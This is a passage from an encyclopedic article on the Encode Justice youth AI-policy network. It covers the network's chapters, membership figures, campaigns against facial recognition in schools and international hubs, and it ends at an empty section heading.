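# The Encode Justice chapter network in the United States and abroad

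## How the chapters began, how they were organised and how many there were

Encode Justice was a youth organisation that campaigned on artificial intelligence (AI) policy in the United States and abroad. Sneha Revanur launched it in July 2020, when she was a 15-year-old high-school student in San Jose, California. It is now called Encode. Every member was in high school or college, according to a profile of Revanur in The Hindu. Chapters did much of the work. Each was a group of student volunteers who used the organisation's name in one state, city, campus or country. They lobbied legislators, taught workshops and opposed facial recognition, which is software that identifies people by comparing images of their faces with stored images.

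Almost every figure for the network's size seems to come from the organisation itself or from Revanur, who gave numbers to reporters. This is normal for a volunteer group, but it matters when comparing the figures.

### The campaign against Proposition 25

Revanur traced her interest to a 2016 investigation by ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, into software that courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. She particularly remembered its finding that the software labelled Black defendants as likely reoffenders at nearly twice the rate of white defendants, according to Metz in *These high school students are fighting for ethical AI* (CNN Business, September 2021). In 2020 she found a measure on her state's ballot that would have written similar tools into law.

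The measure was Proposition 25, a referendum on Senate Bill 10, a 2018 California law that replaced cash bail (the money an arrested person puts up to leave jail before trial) with risk assessment. The Los Angeles Times' *California voters to decide whether to end cash bail system* (2020) reported that the bail industry had forced the referendum. The law was on hold until the vote in November 2020, and a "yes" vote would have brought it into force.

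A pretrial risk assessment gives an arrested person points for traits that research links to reoffending or missing court, such as being under 22. The total helps officials decide whether to release the person, as the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 25* (2020) explained to voters. Opponents argued that the tools are biased because racial disparities already skew the data that go into them, so the scores are likely to reproduce those disparities. Bolts' *California Could End Cash Bail. But is This Alternative Any Better?* set out this argument.

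Under the law, most people in jail for misdemeanours would have gone free within 12 hours without an assessment, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office. Revanur therefore overstated the tool's reach when she later said that it would have applied in pretty much all pretrial cases. The scores would have mattered for felonies and the remaining misdemeanours. Staff would generally have released low-risk people, while high-risk people would have stayed in jail until their first court hearing. Human Rights Watch (2020) nonetheless urged a "no" vote, and also objected to the wide discretion that judges would have had to keep people locked up.

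Revanur's volunteers held town halls, wrote opinion pieces, and phoned and texted voters. Some callers lived far from California. One, a high-school student in Virginia, began calling after seeing Revanur's posts on Instagram and later helped direct the group's advocacy, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'An uprising'* (June 2021). The pandemic had already moved organising online, which made it easy for a state campaign to gain members in other states.

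Voters rejected the measure by 56 per cent to 44, a margin of about 2.1 million votes. Encode Justice has since said it "helped defeat" the measure, which is fair if it means the group was one contributor among several. SPUR (2020), a Californian policy group, noted that the bail bond industry was the main funder of the referendum. The industry had collected about $560 million in bond fees in 2018. Civil-rights groups were divided. Revanur worked with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Southern California, according to The Williams Record, her college newspaper, while the ACLU of Northern California stayed neutral on a law it called "deeply flawed". The effect of a few dozen teenagers is hard to isolate from these other influences.

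The vote also did not eliminate pretrial risk assessment tools. EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020) pointed out that parts of California already used them and that Proposition 25 would have made them mandatory. The state kept cash bail, and courts that already scored defendants could continue to do so.

The campaign mattered to the network because its volunteers stayed together afterwards. Revanur has given different figures for how many there were at the start. In June 2021 she said 10 friends and classmates, in September 2021 she said 15 teenagers besides herself, and in a January 2024 interview with the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which also appears in Encode Justice's *In the News*, she said "20 or 30 kids". In that interview she also said the victory had left her with a network of about 900 students from 30 countries.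 That figure describes the network in 2024, not in November 2020, because ten months after the vote she counted only about 250 volunteers.

### From a sign-up form to the central team

Revanur modelled the group on a professional advocacy organisation. By June 2021 it had more than a dozen US chapters, as well as central teams for policy research and campaign strategy. It absorbed a smaller student group, Data4Humanity, that year.

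On its website, Encode Justice invited students to join through a chapter's sign-up form or, where no chapter existed, to start one. Both options remained after the organisation changed its name to Encode. On its *Our Chapters* page, as archived in November 2025, visitors could click a pin on a map to reach a chapter's volunteer form, or offer to start a new chapter.

Inside the chapter the newcomer joined a team. One chapter wrote in its Encode Justice application form that it and all the others had the same three:

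- The policy team researched and drafted proposals for the organisation's internal think tank.
- The advocacy team lobbied legislators for those proposals, hosted town halls and organised mass calling, texting and emailing.
- The education team helped to write the AI ethics curriculum for workshops at schools and hackathons.

Applicants ranked the teams by interest and wrote at least three sentences about their first choice. They needed no experience.

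A chapter lead ran each chapter. In an undated interview with Boston University, a former Illinois lead described joining Encode Justice and being promoted within it. After facial recognition at the student's high school produced a false identification, a family friend mentioned Encode Justice, and the student joined that January. The student managed the state's operations and political campaigns as Illinois lead, then became chapter director, the central team member who oversaw all the chapters, by then more than 40.

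The chapter director, a student, worked mostly online, using Zoom and Slack every day. The director might meet the Korea chapter one morning and the Egypt chapter or students from India the next. The director called COVID-19 a "blessing in disguise" for the organisation, because a group that began online in a pandemic could add a chapter in another country about as easily as one in the next county.

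The central team supplied campaigns and teaching material. Metz reported that over the summer of 2021 chapters worked in pairs on town halls and on email and phone campaigns, and heard guest speakers from data and privacy groups. Members gave presentations on AI in policing, climate and healthcare. By Encode Justice's own count, these workshops had reached more than 3,000 students in 2021 and more than 20,000 by 2024. The North Carolina chapter's leader told the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, that the central team also ran a project on state AI legislation, to which the chapter contributed a policy memo about North Carolina (EFF (2024)).

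Chapters drafted policy and curriculum for the national organisation as well as carrying out its campaigns. Encode Justice called its chapters "autonomous", but it is less clear what that meant in practice, for instance whether a chapter could decline a national campaign.

By 2024 Encode Justice's central team had grown to resemble the staff of a small advocacy organisation, although its members were students. Revanur was founder and president. A vice president of political affairs dealt with the White House, companies and other activist groups. The team also had a director of international affairs and a director of finance, who had helped to incorporate the organisation as a 501(c)(4), a type of US non-profit with wide freedom to lobby. The former Illinois lead, still in high school, had become vice president of global chapter programs and organised in-person "advocacy sprints" twice a year,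 where chapter leads met lawmakers and technology executives. A chapter projects director advised more than 20 US chapters, according to the speaker biography for SXSW EDU, an education conference.

Encode Justice also had an issue advisory council, which was divided by subject, while the chapters were divided by place. The organisation's 2024 team page listed 22 people on the council across seven subjects: education, healthcare, climate, democracy, national security, criminal justice and labour. National security had five people, and education and labour had one each.

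Encode Justice's funding seems to have grown from very little to enough for a central office. Revanur mentioned a $5,000 grant from the We Are Family Foundation in 2021. By May 2023 the main funder was the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic venture of eBay's founder. That October, the entry *Encode Justice* on InfluenceWatch, a website critical of left-leaning groups, described the organisation as a project of Future Incubator, which handled finances for youth activist groups.

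### The published counts

The table puts the published figures in date order. A dash means that the source gives no figure.

| Date | Members | US states | Countries | Chapters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | – | – | – | more than a dozen in the US | The Christian Science Monitor |
| September 2021 | about 250 | over 35 | 25 | – | Metz |
| probably 2022 | – | – | – | over 40 | Boston University |
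| 1 May 2023 | 600 | – | 30 | – | Politico, reprinted by Encode Justice |
| 10 May 2023 | 600 | – | 40 | – | The Williams Record |
| September 2023 | 800 | – | 30 | – | TIME, reprinted by Encode Justice |
| October 2023 | over 600 | over 40 | over 30 | – | InfluenceWatch |
| around the end of 2023 | close to 900 | – | 30 | – | The Hindu |
| January 2024 | 900 | – | 30 | – | *Bulletin*, reprinted by Encode Justice |
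| 2024 | nearly 1,000 | over 40 | 30 | over 50 | Encode Justice |
| June 2024 | over 1,000 | over 40 | 30 | – | EFF |
| November 2025 | 1,300 | over 40 | 30 | – | Encode |

Reported membership rises steadily except in October 2023, when InfluenceWatch took "over 600" from the organisation's website a month after TIME had printed 800, most likely because nobody had updated the website. The Williams Record's figure of 40 countries looks like a mistake. Nine days earlier, Politico had printed 30 countries with the same 600 members, and a reporter could easily have copied the 40 from the number of states.

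Between May 2023 and November 2025, membership rose 117 per cent, from 600 to 1,300, but the number of countries stayed at 30. The number of states stayed at "over 40" from October 2023 onwards. With only 50 states, that figure could not rise much, but the number of countries could have. Perhaps all the new members came from places that already had some. But the organisation used the same sentence in 2024 and 2025, with students "across over 40 U.S. states and 30 countries", and changed only the number of students. It seems to have updated the headcount without updating the state and country figures. EFF's figures don't independently confirm these, because its article repeats whole phrases from Encode Justice's website.

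If 600 members were divided evenly among 40 chapters, each chapter would have had 15 members, or five for each of the three teams.

The two numbers come from different years, though. CNN Business quoted the former Illinois lead as chapter coordinator in September 2021, so the student joined no later than January 2021. In the Boston University interview, the student mentioned meetings with the White House science office, and Revanur dated the group's first contact with that office to early 2022. The interview therefore dates from about 2022, before anyone published the figure of 600. Membership then was probably between 250 and 600, which would make the average chapter between 6 and 15 students. The organisation's own numbers for 2024 are more consistent, with 1,000 members and 50 chapters giving an average of 20 members per chapter. All of these averages are somewhat high, since "over 40"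 and "over 50" are minimum chapter counts and some members belonged to the central team.

Encode Justice claimed a presence in more than 40 states and 30 countries, over 70 places in all, but it had some 40 chapters in about 2022 and 50 in 2024. Even if each chapter was in a different state or country, 20 to 30 places had members but no chapter. The real number was probably higher, because the organisation also counted campus chapters, and several of those can share a state. The SXSW EDU biography suggests that many of these places were in the United States, since a little over 20 US chapters would cover about half of the states claimed. This is a rough guide, because the chapter projects director may not have advised every US chapter. In states without a chapter, "presence" may have meant only one or a few students.

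None of the published counts comes with a definition of a member. Metz wrote of "volunteers", The Hindu of "active members" and Encode Justice of a "community", and these could be three different groups. The counts may or may not include students who filled in a form but never came to a meeting. Students also graduate, and if nobody removed those who left, the 2025 figure of 1,300 is closer to the total who ever joined than to the number active that year.

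A chapter can stay on a map long after its lead has left for college. One outside check on whether a chapter is active is membership in the Electronic Frontier Alliance, a US network of independent local digital-rights groups supported by the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The alliance asks groups to have at least three active members and three months of activity before joining, and asks chapters of larger organisations to be able to act on their own. By June 2024, Encode Justice's North Carolina, Oregon and Georgia chapters had joined. Joining is optional, so there were at least three working chapters in the United States, and others may have been active too.

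## State chapters and the campaign against facial recognition in schools

Of the three chapters in the Electronic Frontier Alliance, North Carolina's has given the fullest account of its work, in an interview its leader gave to EFF in June 2024. Because the leader was describing the chapter's own projects, the interview is better evidence of what the students tried to do than of what they changed, for which town and state records are more reliable.

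### North Carolina

Most members came from the area around Research Triangle Park, a cluster of technology companies near Raleigh and Durham. The Electronic Frontier Alliance's *Encode Justice NC* page lists the chapter in Charlotte, well over 100 miles away, perhaps because whoever registered it lived there.

The chapter taught a workshop on AI in policing and surveillance with Paving Tomorrow, a national organisation. It also used an online survey to collect testimonies from students about surveillance in their schools. The leader did not say how many people came to the workshop or answered the survey.

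Its most ambitious project was in Cary, a town next to Raleigh, where members lobbied the council to pass an ACLU model bill on police surveillance. They won the support of the civil-rights group Emancipate NC, the local computer-security conference BSides RDU, and the Alliance. EFF has worked with the Alliance's member groups and the ACLU to pass such laws since 2016.

The ACLU calls this kind of law Community Control Over Police Surveillance, or CCOPS. It does not ban any technology outright. It makes the police and other local departments get the council's approval before they acquire a surveillance tool or use an existing one in a new way. The procedure in the ACLU's *An Act To Promote Transparency and Protect Civil Rights and Civil Liberties* (2024) runs roughly as follows:

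1. The department publishes an impact report on the tool's purpose, cost and possible harm to civil liberties. It also publishes a use policy with limits on how staff collect, keep and share the data.
2. Both documents stay online for at least 21 days before the council holds a public hearing.
3. The council votes. It may approve the tool only if the benefits outweigh the costs, the proposal protects civil liberties and the tool will not have a disparate impact on any community.
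4. The department reports every year on how it used the tool, whom it shared data with, what complaints it received and what it spent. The council then decides whether the tool still meets the standard.

Departments must also start seeking approval within 120 days for tools they already own. If the council has not approved a tool within 180 days of receiving the paperwork, the department must stop using it. Anyone can sue over a violation, and a knowing violation is a misdemeanour with a fine of up to $2,500.

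The ACLU of Wisconsin counts 26 jurisdictions that have adopted CCOPS laws. Cary does not seem to be one of them, and there is no known record of a council vote on the bill. INDY Week reported in 2026 that Cary police have had access to privately owned licence-plate cameras since March 2025 under an agreement with the property owners. Police ran about 3,200 searches in a little over a year and recorded no reason for 58 per cent of them. INDY Week had to file a public records request to learn this. The model bill would have required the council to vote on the agreement after a public hearing, and the police to publish a yearly account of their searches.

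Nearby Durham went further in 2026, when its council passed a resolution that resembles a CCOPS law, according to *N.C. City Sets Strict Limits on Police Drones, Cameras and Surveillance Data*. The resolution requires the city manager to write privacy, AI and encryption rules into city policies, but it does not have the force of an ordinance. There is no sign that the chapter was involved.

The students also lobbied the state legislature for a bill on social media addiction and young people's data privacy. The leader did not name the bill, so it is hard to find out what happened to it. North Carolina later passed House Bill 959, on students' use of social media and devices, but NC TECH, a trade association, lists it among the bills of the 2025 session, a year after the interview. The chapter must have lobbied for a different bill, possibly a predecessor.

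The one finished product that anyone can look up is the chapter's policy memo, which it wrote for legislators, campaigners and the press.

### Reports and events from other chapters

The memo was one of 14 reports for Encode Justice's *StateAI Legislative Project*, each written by a different chapter on its state's AI laws. Each report assessed three to five existing policies, pointed out gaps, and listed the universities, companies and agencies with a stake in the subject.

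Encode Justice credited 47 people across the reports, an average of between three and four credits per report. New York had nine contributors, California seven, and Oregon and Texas six each. North Carolina had two. Oklahoma and D.C. had one each, and D.C.'s contributor was also one of the project's two directors. The same two students worked on both the Maryland and Virginia reports. Encode Justice's figures for 2024 imply about 20 members per chapter, so either most members worked on other things or many were not very active.

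Oregon's report is the main evidence of that chapter's work. The chapter's entry with the Electronic Frontier Alliance includes no city, and its only web address is an Instagram account. The Georgia chapter, which the Alliance lists in Atlanta, did not contribute a report.

Encode later featured its California and New York chapters on its website. The California chapter had held a summit at UC Berkeley with AI policy organisations to teach students how AI startups can have a social impact. The New York chapter had worked on civil liberties with the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), the New York Times, the Distributed AI Research Institute and the Justice Education Project, but Encode did not explain what the chapter did with any of these partners.

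### The Massachusetts week of action in 2021

Several chapters campaigned against facial recognition in schools. In an early action in Massachusetts, Encode Justice, the ACLU of Massachusetts and the Student Immigrant Movement began a "Student Week of Action" on 13 September 2021.

The students wanted state legislators to pass companion bills, S.47 in the Senate and H.135 in the House. The bills would have stopped government agencies from using facial recognition to track people in places such as schools, parks and libraries. According to the ACLU of Massachusetts, police would also have needed a warrant to run a face search, except in emergencies. News reports had found that more than 50 educational institutions, including a Massachusetts high school, had tested or adopted software from Clearview AI, whose database held billions of photos taken from the web.

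The programme in ACLU of Massachusetts' *Face Surveillance* was mostly remote. The ACLU ran a text and phone bank on Monday, and the Student Immigrant Movement ran a text bank on Wednesday. On Thursday, students who posted a short video could get a free T-shirt. Encode Justice's own event was an email bank on Friday evening. WHDH (2021) carried a news-service report of the launch, which is independent evidence that the campaign happened, but the organisers do not seem to have published participant numbers. It is unclear how much a Massachusetts chapter did, because the ACLU credited Encode Justice as a whole. The ACLU had been campaigning on the issue since 2019.

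Neither bill passed. According to the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to regulate face surveillance* (2021), the Senate bill went into a study order in July 2022, which in Massachusetts usually means a bill will not advance that session. The Legislature also recorded that the House bill became a new draft, H.5091, the same month. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists that draft's final status as "No further action taken".

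Legislators have tried again since. The Senate's current version was still in the Ways and Means committee on 24 November 2026, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to implement the recommendations of the special commission* (2025). A House version reached the equivalent House committee in October 2025 and was still there in August 2026. The House bill would not give the students everything they asked for in 2021. It would restrict the police but only require other public agencies to record and report their face searches, so a public school could apparently still run its own system.

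### New York's ban in 2023

New York had the only statewide ban the students could cite, and the chapters do not deserve credit for it. It began in Lockport, a small city near Buffalo, where the school district installed a system with 300 cameras that scanned the faces of people entering its buildings and compared them with a list of people barred from school property (Foss, *Amid moratorium, state issues report on use of biometrics in school settings*, 2023). Four Lockport families sued the state education department in 2020 with the NYCLU's help (WAMC, *New York state bans facial recognition technology in schools*, 2023). The legislature then suspended the use of almost all biometric technology in schools, pending a state report.

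The report came out in August 2023. On 27 September, New York's education commissioner banned schools in the state from buying or using facial recognition. The order let schools decide for themselves whether to use other biometrics, such as fingerprints (New York State Education Department, 2023).

New York made its decision exactly a year before the chapters' main days of action. Encode Justice and its partners credited the state with the decision on their campaign site, Ban Facial Recognition, and asked other states to follow its example.

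### The arguments on both sides

The students' first argument was that the software misidentifies people. A system like Lockport's checks every face at the door, and nearly all of those faces belong to people who are not on the list, so even a small error rate matters. For example, if a school scanned 1,000 students ten times a day and the software wrongly flagged one scan in 10,000, it would raise one false alarm every school day on average. Studies cited in the New York report found that false matches may be more common for people of colour, women, transgender and nonbinary people, and children, who are most of the people at a school's door.

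In a 2024 email to supporters, Fight for the Future, a US digital-rights group, described a meeting between Encode Justice members and the federal Education Department's Office for Civil Rights. The students told officials that facial recognition had led to false accusations against "a handful of their peers", who had been sent to the principal's office and were too afraid to speak publicly. The email did not name a school, so outsiders cannot check the claim. The claim resembles the former Illinois lead's account of a false identification at school.

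The government relations director of the Security Industry Association, which represents companies that sell security technology, told Foss that demographic differences in accuracy were "mostly a solved problem" in the newest systems. That may be true of the best products, but a school district might not buy one of those or know how to identify them. Even a system with equal error rates across demographic groups would still produce some false alarms.

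The students' other argument is that facial recognition has chilling effects, which more accurate software would not fix and might worsen. Students who know that a camera can identify them may be less willing to speak freely, join a protest or be seen with certain friends. A youth leader from Encode Justice made this case in Massachusetts in 2021, saying that every student has a right to learn without fear of being tracked. The campaign cited research on adults' willingness to attend political events, which is relevant but does not cover schools.

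The main argument for the technology is that it helps schools screen visitors. In *New York Lifts Ban on Biometric Technologies in K-12 Schools* (2023), the Security Industry Association argued that schools already screen adults at the door and that software can do it faster. It said that Lockport's system had flagged several people legally barred from school grounds, including sex offenders, in the few months it ran before the pandemic, and that the system collected no student data. The association proposed allowing facial recognition for security, and for student services only where parents consent.

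In the state's survey, 22 per cent of districts planned to use facial recognition and another 54 per cent were open to it. The association took this to mean that most districts saw its value, but that overstates the result, because a district can be open to the technology without being convinced of its value. Some school officials cared more about who decides. The head of a Long Island school boards' association told Newsday that he agreed with many of the state's concerns but thought security decisions should be local.

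The Lockport example is the best evidence on the vendors' side, but it is weak because it comes from a trade group and gives no exact number of people caught or of false alarms. It also describes the system spotting barred visitors, which is useful but not the same as stopping an attack. The commissioner similarly noted in her order that there was little information about real cases in which the technology had helped prevent violence. The state report accepted that safety concerns could justify using it on visitors, so the vendors' narrower proposal is harder to dismiss than a system that tracks students around the building.

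### The actions of September 2024

Encode Justice and Fight for the Future took the campaign to four places on 27 and 28 September 2024. The details below come from Fight for the Future's press release *Students Across the Country Call for a Back-to-School Ban on Facial Recognition* (2024).

| Place | Organisers | What they did | Whom they addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, D.C. | Fight for the Future, Defending Rights & Dissent, EPIC | Delivered nearly 12,000 petition signatures by hand | US Department of Education |
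| California (online) | California chapter, with a speaker from the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition | Held a "learn-athon" and sent emails | California State Board of Education |
| Georgia (online) | Georgia chapter | Taught students about facial recognition and sent emails | Georgia State Board of Education |
| New York (Prospect Park, Brooklyn) | New York chapter, Surveillance Technology Oversight Project | Collected signatures and wrote letters | US Department of Education and state lawmakers |

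A 2023 White House order required the federal education department to publish resources on AI in schools. The organisers asked the department to use these resources to advise schools to reject facial recognition, and they asked state education agencies to ban the technology immediately.

Fight for the Future reported that "dozens" of student organisers and privacy advocates attended across all the events. The 12,000 signatures are a poor measure of the chapters' reach, because Fight for the Future also asked its own email list to sign. No chapter appears among the organisers in Washington.

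Dozens of civil-rights and education groups had made a similar demand in March 2024, when they asked the department to ban the use of federal money for school surveillance technology, according to *Civil Rights Groups Seek Federal Funding Ban on AI-Powered Surveillance Tools* (Langreo, 2024).

In November 2024, two months after the actions, the U.S. Department of Education's Office for Civil Rights, which had met with the students, published *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence*. K-12 Dive counted 21 examples of possible discrimination in it. In one, a school's facial recognition system repeatedly flags Black students by mistake, staff pull them out of class, and other students start calling them criminals. The office said a complaint like this would probably give it reason to open an investigation.

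This is the closest thing to a federal result, and the students may have had some influence on it. The timing fits, and the example closely matches what they had described. But many other groups were pressing the department, and no public record connects the example to the students' meeting. The document also fell well short of the students' demand for advice against using the technology at all. It explained how existing civil-rights law applied to AI and created no new legal standard. The new administration removed it along with much other guidance in January 2025, as The Washington Times (2025) reported, and the department now marks it as formally rescinded.

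Neither the California nor the Georgia board appears to have imposed a ban. New York legislators were already considering a bill to write the school ban into law before the students gathered in Prospect Park. A later version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2025), would have covered nearly all biometric technology, with exceptions such as fingerprint logins for school devices. It passed the Senate in June 2025 and went to the Assembly's education committee, according to Open States' *Relates to banning the use of biometric identifying technology in schools* (2025). The Senate passed another bill with the same aim by 38 votes to 22 on 1 June 2026, and LegiScan's *NY S09643* (2026) shows it going to the same committee that day. Until a bill becomes law, New York's ban on facial recognition in schools depends on the 2023 order, which a future commissioner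 could replace.

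## Chapters and regional hubs outside the United States

Chapters in the United States could lobby a town council or state legislature for a particular bill. Encode asked volunteers abroad for a looser mix of research, teaching and keeping in touch. It described two roles in an undated international recruitment document, which links to a report Encode uploaded in January 2025.

An Organizer runs activities in a city or a whole country. Organizers must write at least one policy report or memo about the country, hold a minimum number of workshops (the document gives no figure), and provide whatever curricula and briefings the education lead requests. These duties are fairly demanding for a student volunteer. Research, press work and coalition-building are optional. The memo requirement resembles the StateAI project, in which US chapters reported on their own states' laws.

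A Supporter is a local contact who knows the country's technology policy and offers advice, feedback and introductions. Supporters are not required to lead anything. The organisation claims to be in 30 countries, but that figure may include countries with only one Supporter and no chapter.

Encode also wanted recruits to work on international consultations and to build a worldwide campaign around AI 2030, its policy platform.

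### The AI 2030 platform

Encode Justice released *AI 2030* (Revanur, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) on 16 May 2024, a few days before an AI summit in Seoul. Five members aged 19 to 22 wrote the paper, which lists 22 demands for governments and companies to meet by 2030. Nine concern trust and human connection, such as labels on AI-generated content. The rest include independent audits for bias, a global fund to retrain workers, a treaty against fully autonomous offensive weapons, and an international authority to set safety standards and monitor the movement of large-scale computing hardware. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed the paper.

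A volunteer could press a national government for audits or labels, but could do little about a global authority. The platform reached people beyond the organisation's members. One of its two signatories from mainland China found it when friends shared it on social media, according to the South China Morning Post's *Student AI activists at Encode Justice release 22 goals for 2030* (2024). Encode said in a news report it reposted that student and youth organisations from dozens of universities around the world backed the platform.

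### The record behind Encode's list of past actions

Encode gave its recruits several examples of the network's past work. The easiest to confirm are two white papers on autonomous weapons, which people from its Dutch and Indian groups wrote and Encode Justice published on 15 October 2024. *The Technical Risks of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2024) presents the papers together as a policy brief. According to its introduction on the web forum LessWrong, they were written in response to the "rolling text", a working draft from a UN group of governmental experts.

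In September 2024 the draft rolling text referred to bias in data sets and to automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Colijn and Podar (2024), in *Whitepaper on algorithmic bias in (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argued that these two categories leave out other kinds of bias. They defined bias as any flaw in an algorithmic system that makes its estimate differ from the true value. This is broader than the usual statistical meaning, which covers only errors that remain on average over many estimates.

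The other paper argued that these weapons are too opaque for people to work out why a system made a particular decision. In a later version, Colijn and Podar (2025) added that "grokking" could make a weapon behave in ways its designers never intended. The point about opacity is common, but the one about grokking is shakier. Researchers generally use the word for a network that suddenly begins to generalise during training, long after it has memorised its examples, and not for a weapon changing its behaviour on the battlefield.

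Encode said it had presented these findings to diplomatic delegations and had testified twice at UN negotiations in favour of a binding treaty. The testimony is plausible, since non-governmental organisations can attend the expert group as observers, but it is hard to confirm. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), which covers two days of UN talks in New York in May 2025, does not list Encode among the speakers. UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office, also did not post a statement from Encode for those talks. Members may have spoken at other sessions or on behalf of a coalition, and the recruitment document may predate the May talks.

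Digital Watch's *Open Forum #73 The Need for Regulating Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024) is an independent record of a panel on 16 December 2024. Someone from Encode Justice spoke there as part of the Stop Killer Robots coalition, but from the audience, which is a much smaller role than giving testimony. At the same panel, Austria's ambassador said that states had not yet agreed on a mandate to negotiate, so Encode probably used "negotiations" loosely for the expert group's discussions.

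Encode also listed submissions to the UN, UNESCO, the European Commission and several global safety summits, on topics including the AI divide between richer and poorer countries. The personal website of Encode Africa's regional lead lists a report on this divide as a contribution to "the Encode Justice Safety Summit". If Encode meant this report, it may have been presented at the organisation's own event rather than at a summit of governments.

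The remaining examples are a global conference in Nigeria on the future of AI and support for the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation. As evidence for its list, Encode linked to its own videos and files and to a UN page of endorsements. No independent record of the Nigerian conference seems to be available.

### France

Encode featured three chapters on its chapters page in November 2025, and only the French one was outside the United States. That chapter had sent the European Commission recommendations on the Hiroshima process, through which the G7 drew up voluntary principles for organisations developing advanced AI. Encode gave no date for the recommendations, but the students were probably answering the survey that opened on 13 October 2023 with the Commission's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* (2023).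 The survey closed a week later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on Draft G7 Guiding Principles* (2023).

The chapter emphasised environmental protection, transparency, ethical oversight and AI education around the world. The survey informed the final principles, according to the European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles*. The chapter's own influence is difficult to judge, because the students' text does not seem to be public and outsiders can't compare it with any changes to the draft. The overlap on transparency doesn't show influence, because the draft already asked developers to report publicly on their systems.

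Encode also said that the chapter planned to contribute to a consultation on AI datasets by the French data protection authority. If the G7 survey was the one from 2023, Encode was still describing this as a plan two years later, most likely because nobody had updated the entry.

The president of the French group was a master's student at Sciences Po in Paris, according to a speaker profile from CPDP, a conference on privacy and data protection. Many members of the Canadian group were also at university, so members of these two chapters were probably older on average than those in the US chapters run by high-school students.

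### Canada

Encode Canada's best-documented work is its events in Montreal. On 22 August 2025, six members gave a ten-minute spoken-word performance at the MUTEK Forum, a conference attached to a festival of electronic music and digital art. MUTEK Forum's *System Reboot presented by Encode Canada* (2025) describes a story in which the six enter a corrupted computer program called AI_Governance. The program crashes because it lacks transparency, culture and equity, and they try to repair it with advice from letters from a future in which AI regulation works.

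Das-Brown (2025) covered the performance for The Link, a student newspaper in Montreal, and quoted a member who was happy to "hear everybody laugh". The article is good evidence that the event took place and that people enjoyed it, though it gives no attendance figure. A day pass cost $110 before fees and taxes, so many in the audience probably worked in digital arts or technology.

The chapter had a co-director, whom the MUTEK Forum described as a fourth-year student at McGill University. According to a separate MUTEK Forum profile, another member had spent two years on its events team by then, so the group was active by about 2023. One US chapter had described three teams as standard, none of them an events team, which suggests that chapters abroad could organise themselves differently.

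Encode Canada then organised a larger meeting, the *Next Gen AI Forum* (2026), held on 30 January 2026 in Montreal and online through Zoom. The organisers also announced "hubs" in Ghana, India, Kazakhstan, the United Kingdom and Türkiye. Each was a local meeting place for this one online event, not a regional grouping like Encode Africa. The event appeared under the account of Encode International, the name the network outside the United States used to list events in 2026.

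Panels covered the future of work, careers in AI governance and safety, and what international shifts in AI governance mean for the "Global Majority", a term for people in Africa, Asia, Latin America and elsewhere outside the rich West. In the last hour, small groups were to discuss young people's priorities and regional gaps and suggest practical policies.

That hour began at 1 p.m. in Montreal, which was 11 p.m. in Kazakhstan and 11.30 p.m. in India, where the workshop would have ended after midnight. The organisers wanted participants from outside the West to shape the recommendations, but the timetable made it hard for some to stay until the end.

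The event page shows that 228 people "went". This is probably closer to a count of registrations than of attendance, because the site shows people as "going" before an event and apparently changes the word afterward. The number also doesn't distinguish people in Montreal from those at the other venues or at home, or people who stayed for the workshop from those who watched one panel.

The organisers promised a short outcome brief for the India AI Impact Summit, an international meeting that opened on 16 February, 17 days after the forum. Someone seems to have written it, because the Encode Africa regional lead lists a briefing on the takeaways and action points of the "Next Gen AI Governance Summit", probably the same event under a slightly different name. However, the text does not appear to be public, and there is no sign that the summit used it. Another Canadian pre-summit event, held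 in Toronto on 19 January, does have a published report, the University of Waterloo's *India-Canada AI Dialogue 2026* (2026). India's consulate helped to organise that event, which gave it a more obvious route to the summit's hosts.

### Africa

Encode Africa is a regional hub. Its lead studies political science in Türkiye and works with young Africans on the continent and in the diaspora. The lead says they introduced AI Safety Action Weeks, an AI Safety Essentials Fellowship and a campus organising circle. These were meant to help students find careers in AI safety, whereas the US chapters campaign for particular laws.

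Encode Africa's *AI Safety Action Weeks January Edition* (2026) ran online and required no experience. It offered live sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, paper readings and small practical tasks called "quests", and was meant as a first step towards the fellowship.

Later editions each had a theme. In the *February Edition*, one session covered whether language models in African languages should be a priority, and another covered how AI bias affects African identities. The *March Edition* argued for AI regulation in Africa and gave advice on careers in AI governance. For the *April Edition*, Encode Africa planned six tasks, including policy briefs and treaty analysis, to prepare participants for debates on autonomous weapons at the UN and the African Union. Of the African programme's work, these tasks were the most similar to the white papers of 2024.

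The *May Edition* covered alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on human values and intentions. The *June Edition* covered AI in science, including research that could also help someone make a biological weapon. Neither these pages nor the Canadian forum's page mentioned AI 2030, though several of the subjects overlap with it.

| Edition in 2026 | Theme | Number on the event page | State of the page |
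|---|---|---|---|
| January | Introduction to AI safety | 85 "went" | Event over |
| February | Identity and AI | 49 "went" | Event over |
| March | AI and law | 34 "went" | Event over |
| April | AI and diplomacy | 11 "going" | Registration open |
| May | Capabilities and alignment | 14 "going" | Registration open |
| June | AI and science | 11 "going" | Registration open |

Registrations fell by 60 per cent from January to March, perhaps partly because January was the launch and had a general subject, while a week on law appeals to fewer people. The figures for April to June do not show that the decline continued, because they come from pages that were still accepting registrations, and people often sign up for free online events at the last minute. There does not seem to be a page for a July edition, but Encode Africa may have stopped for the summer or moved its events elsewhere.

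These counts also have the same weakness as the Canadian one. Someone who registered in January and never opened the video link could be among the 85. A better measure would be how many participants went on to the fellowship, or how many campuses had active organisers, but neither figure seems to be public.

### Other countries

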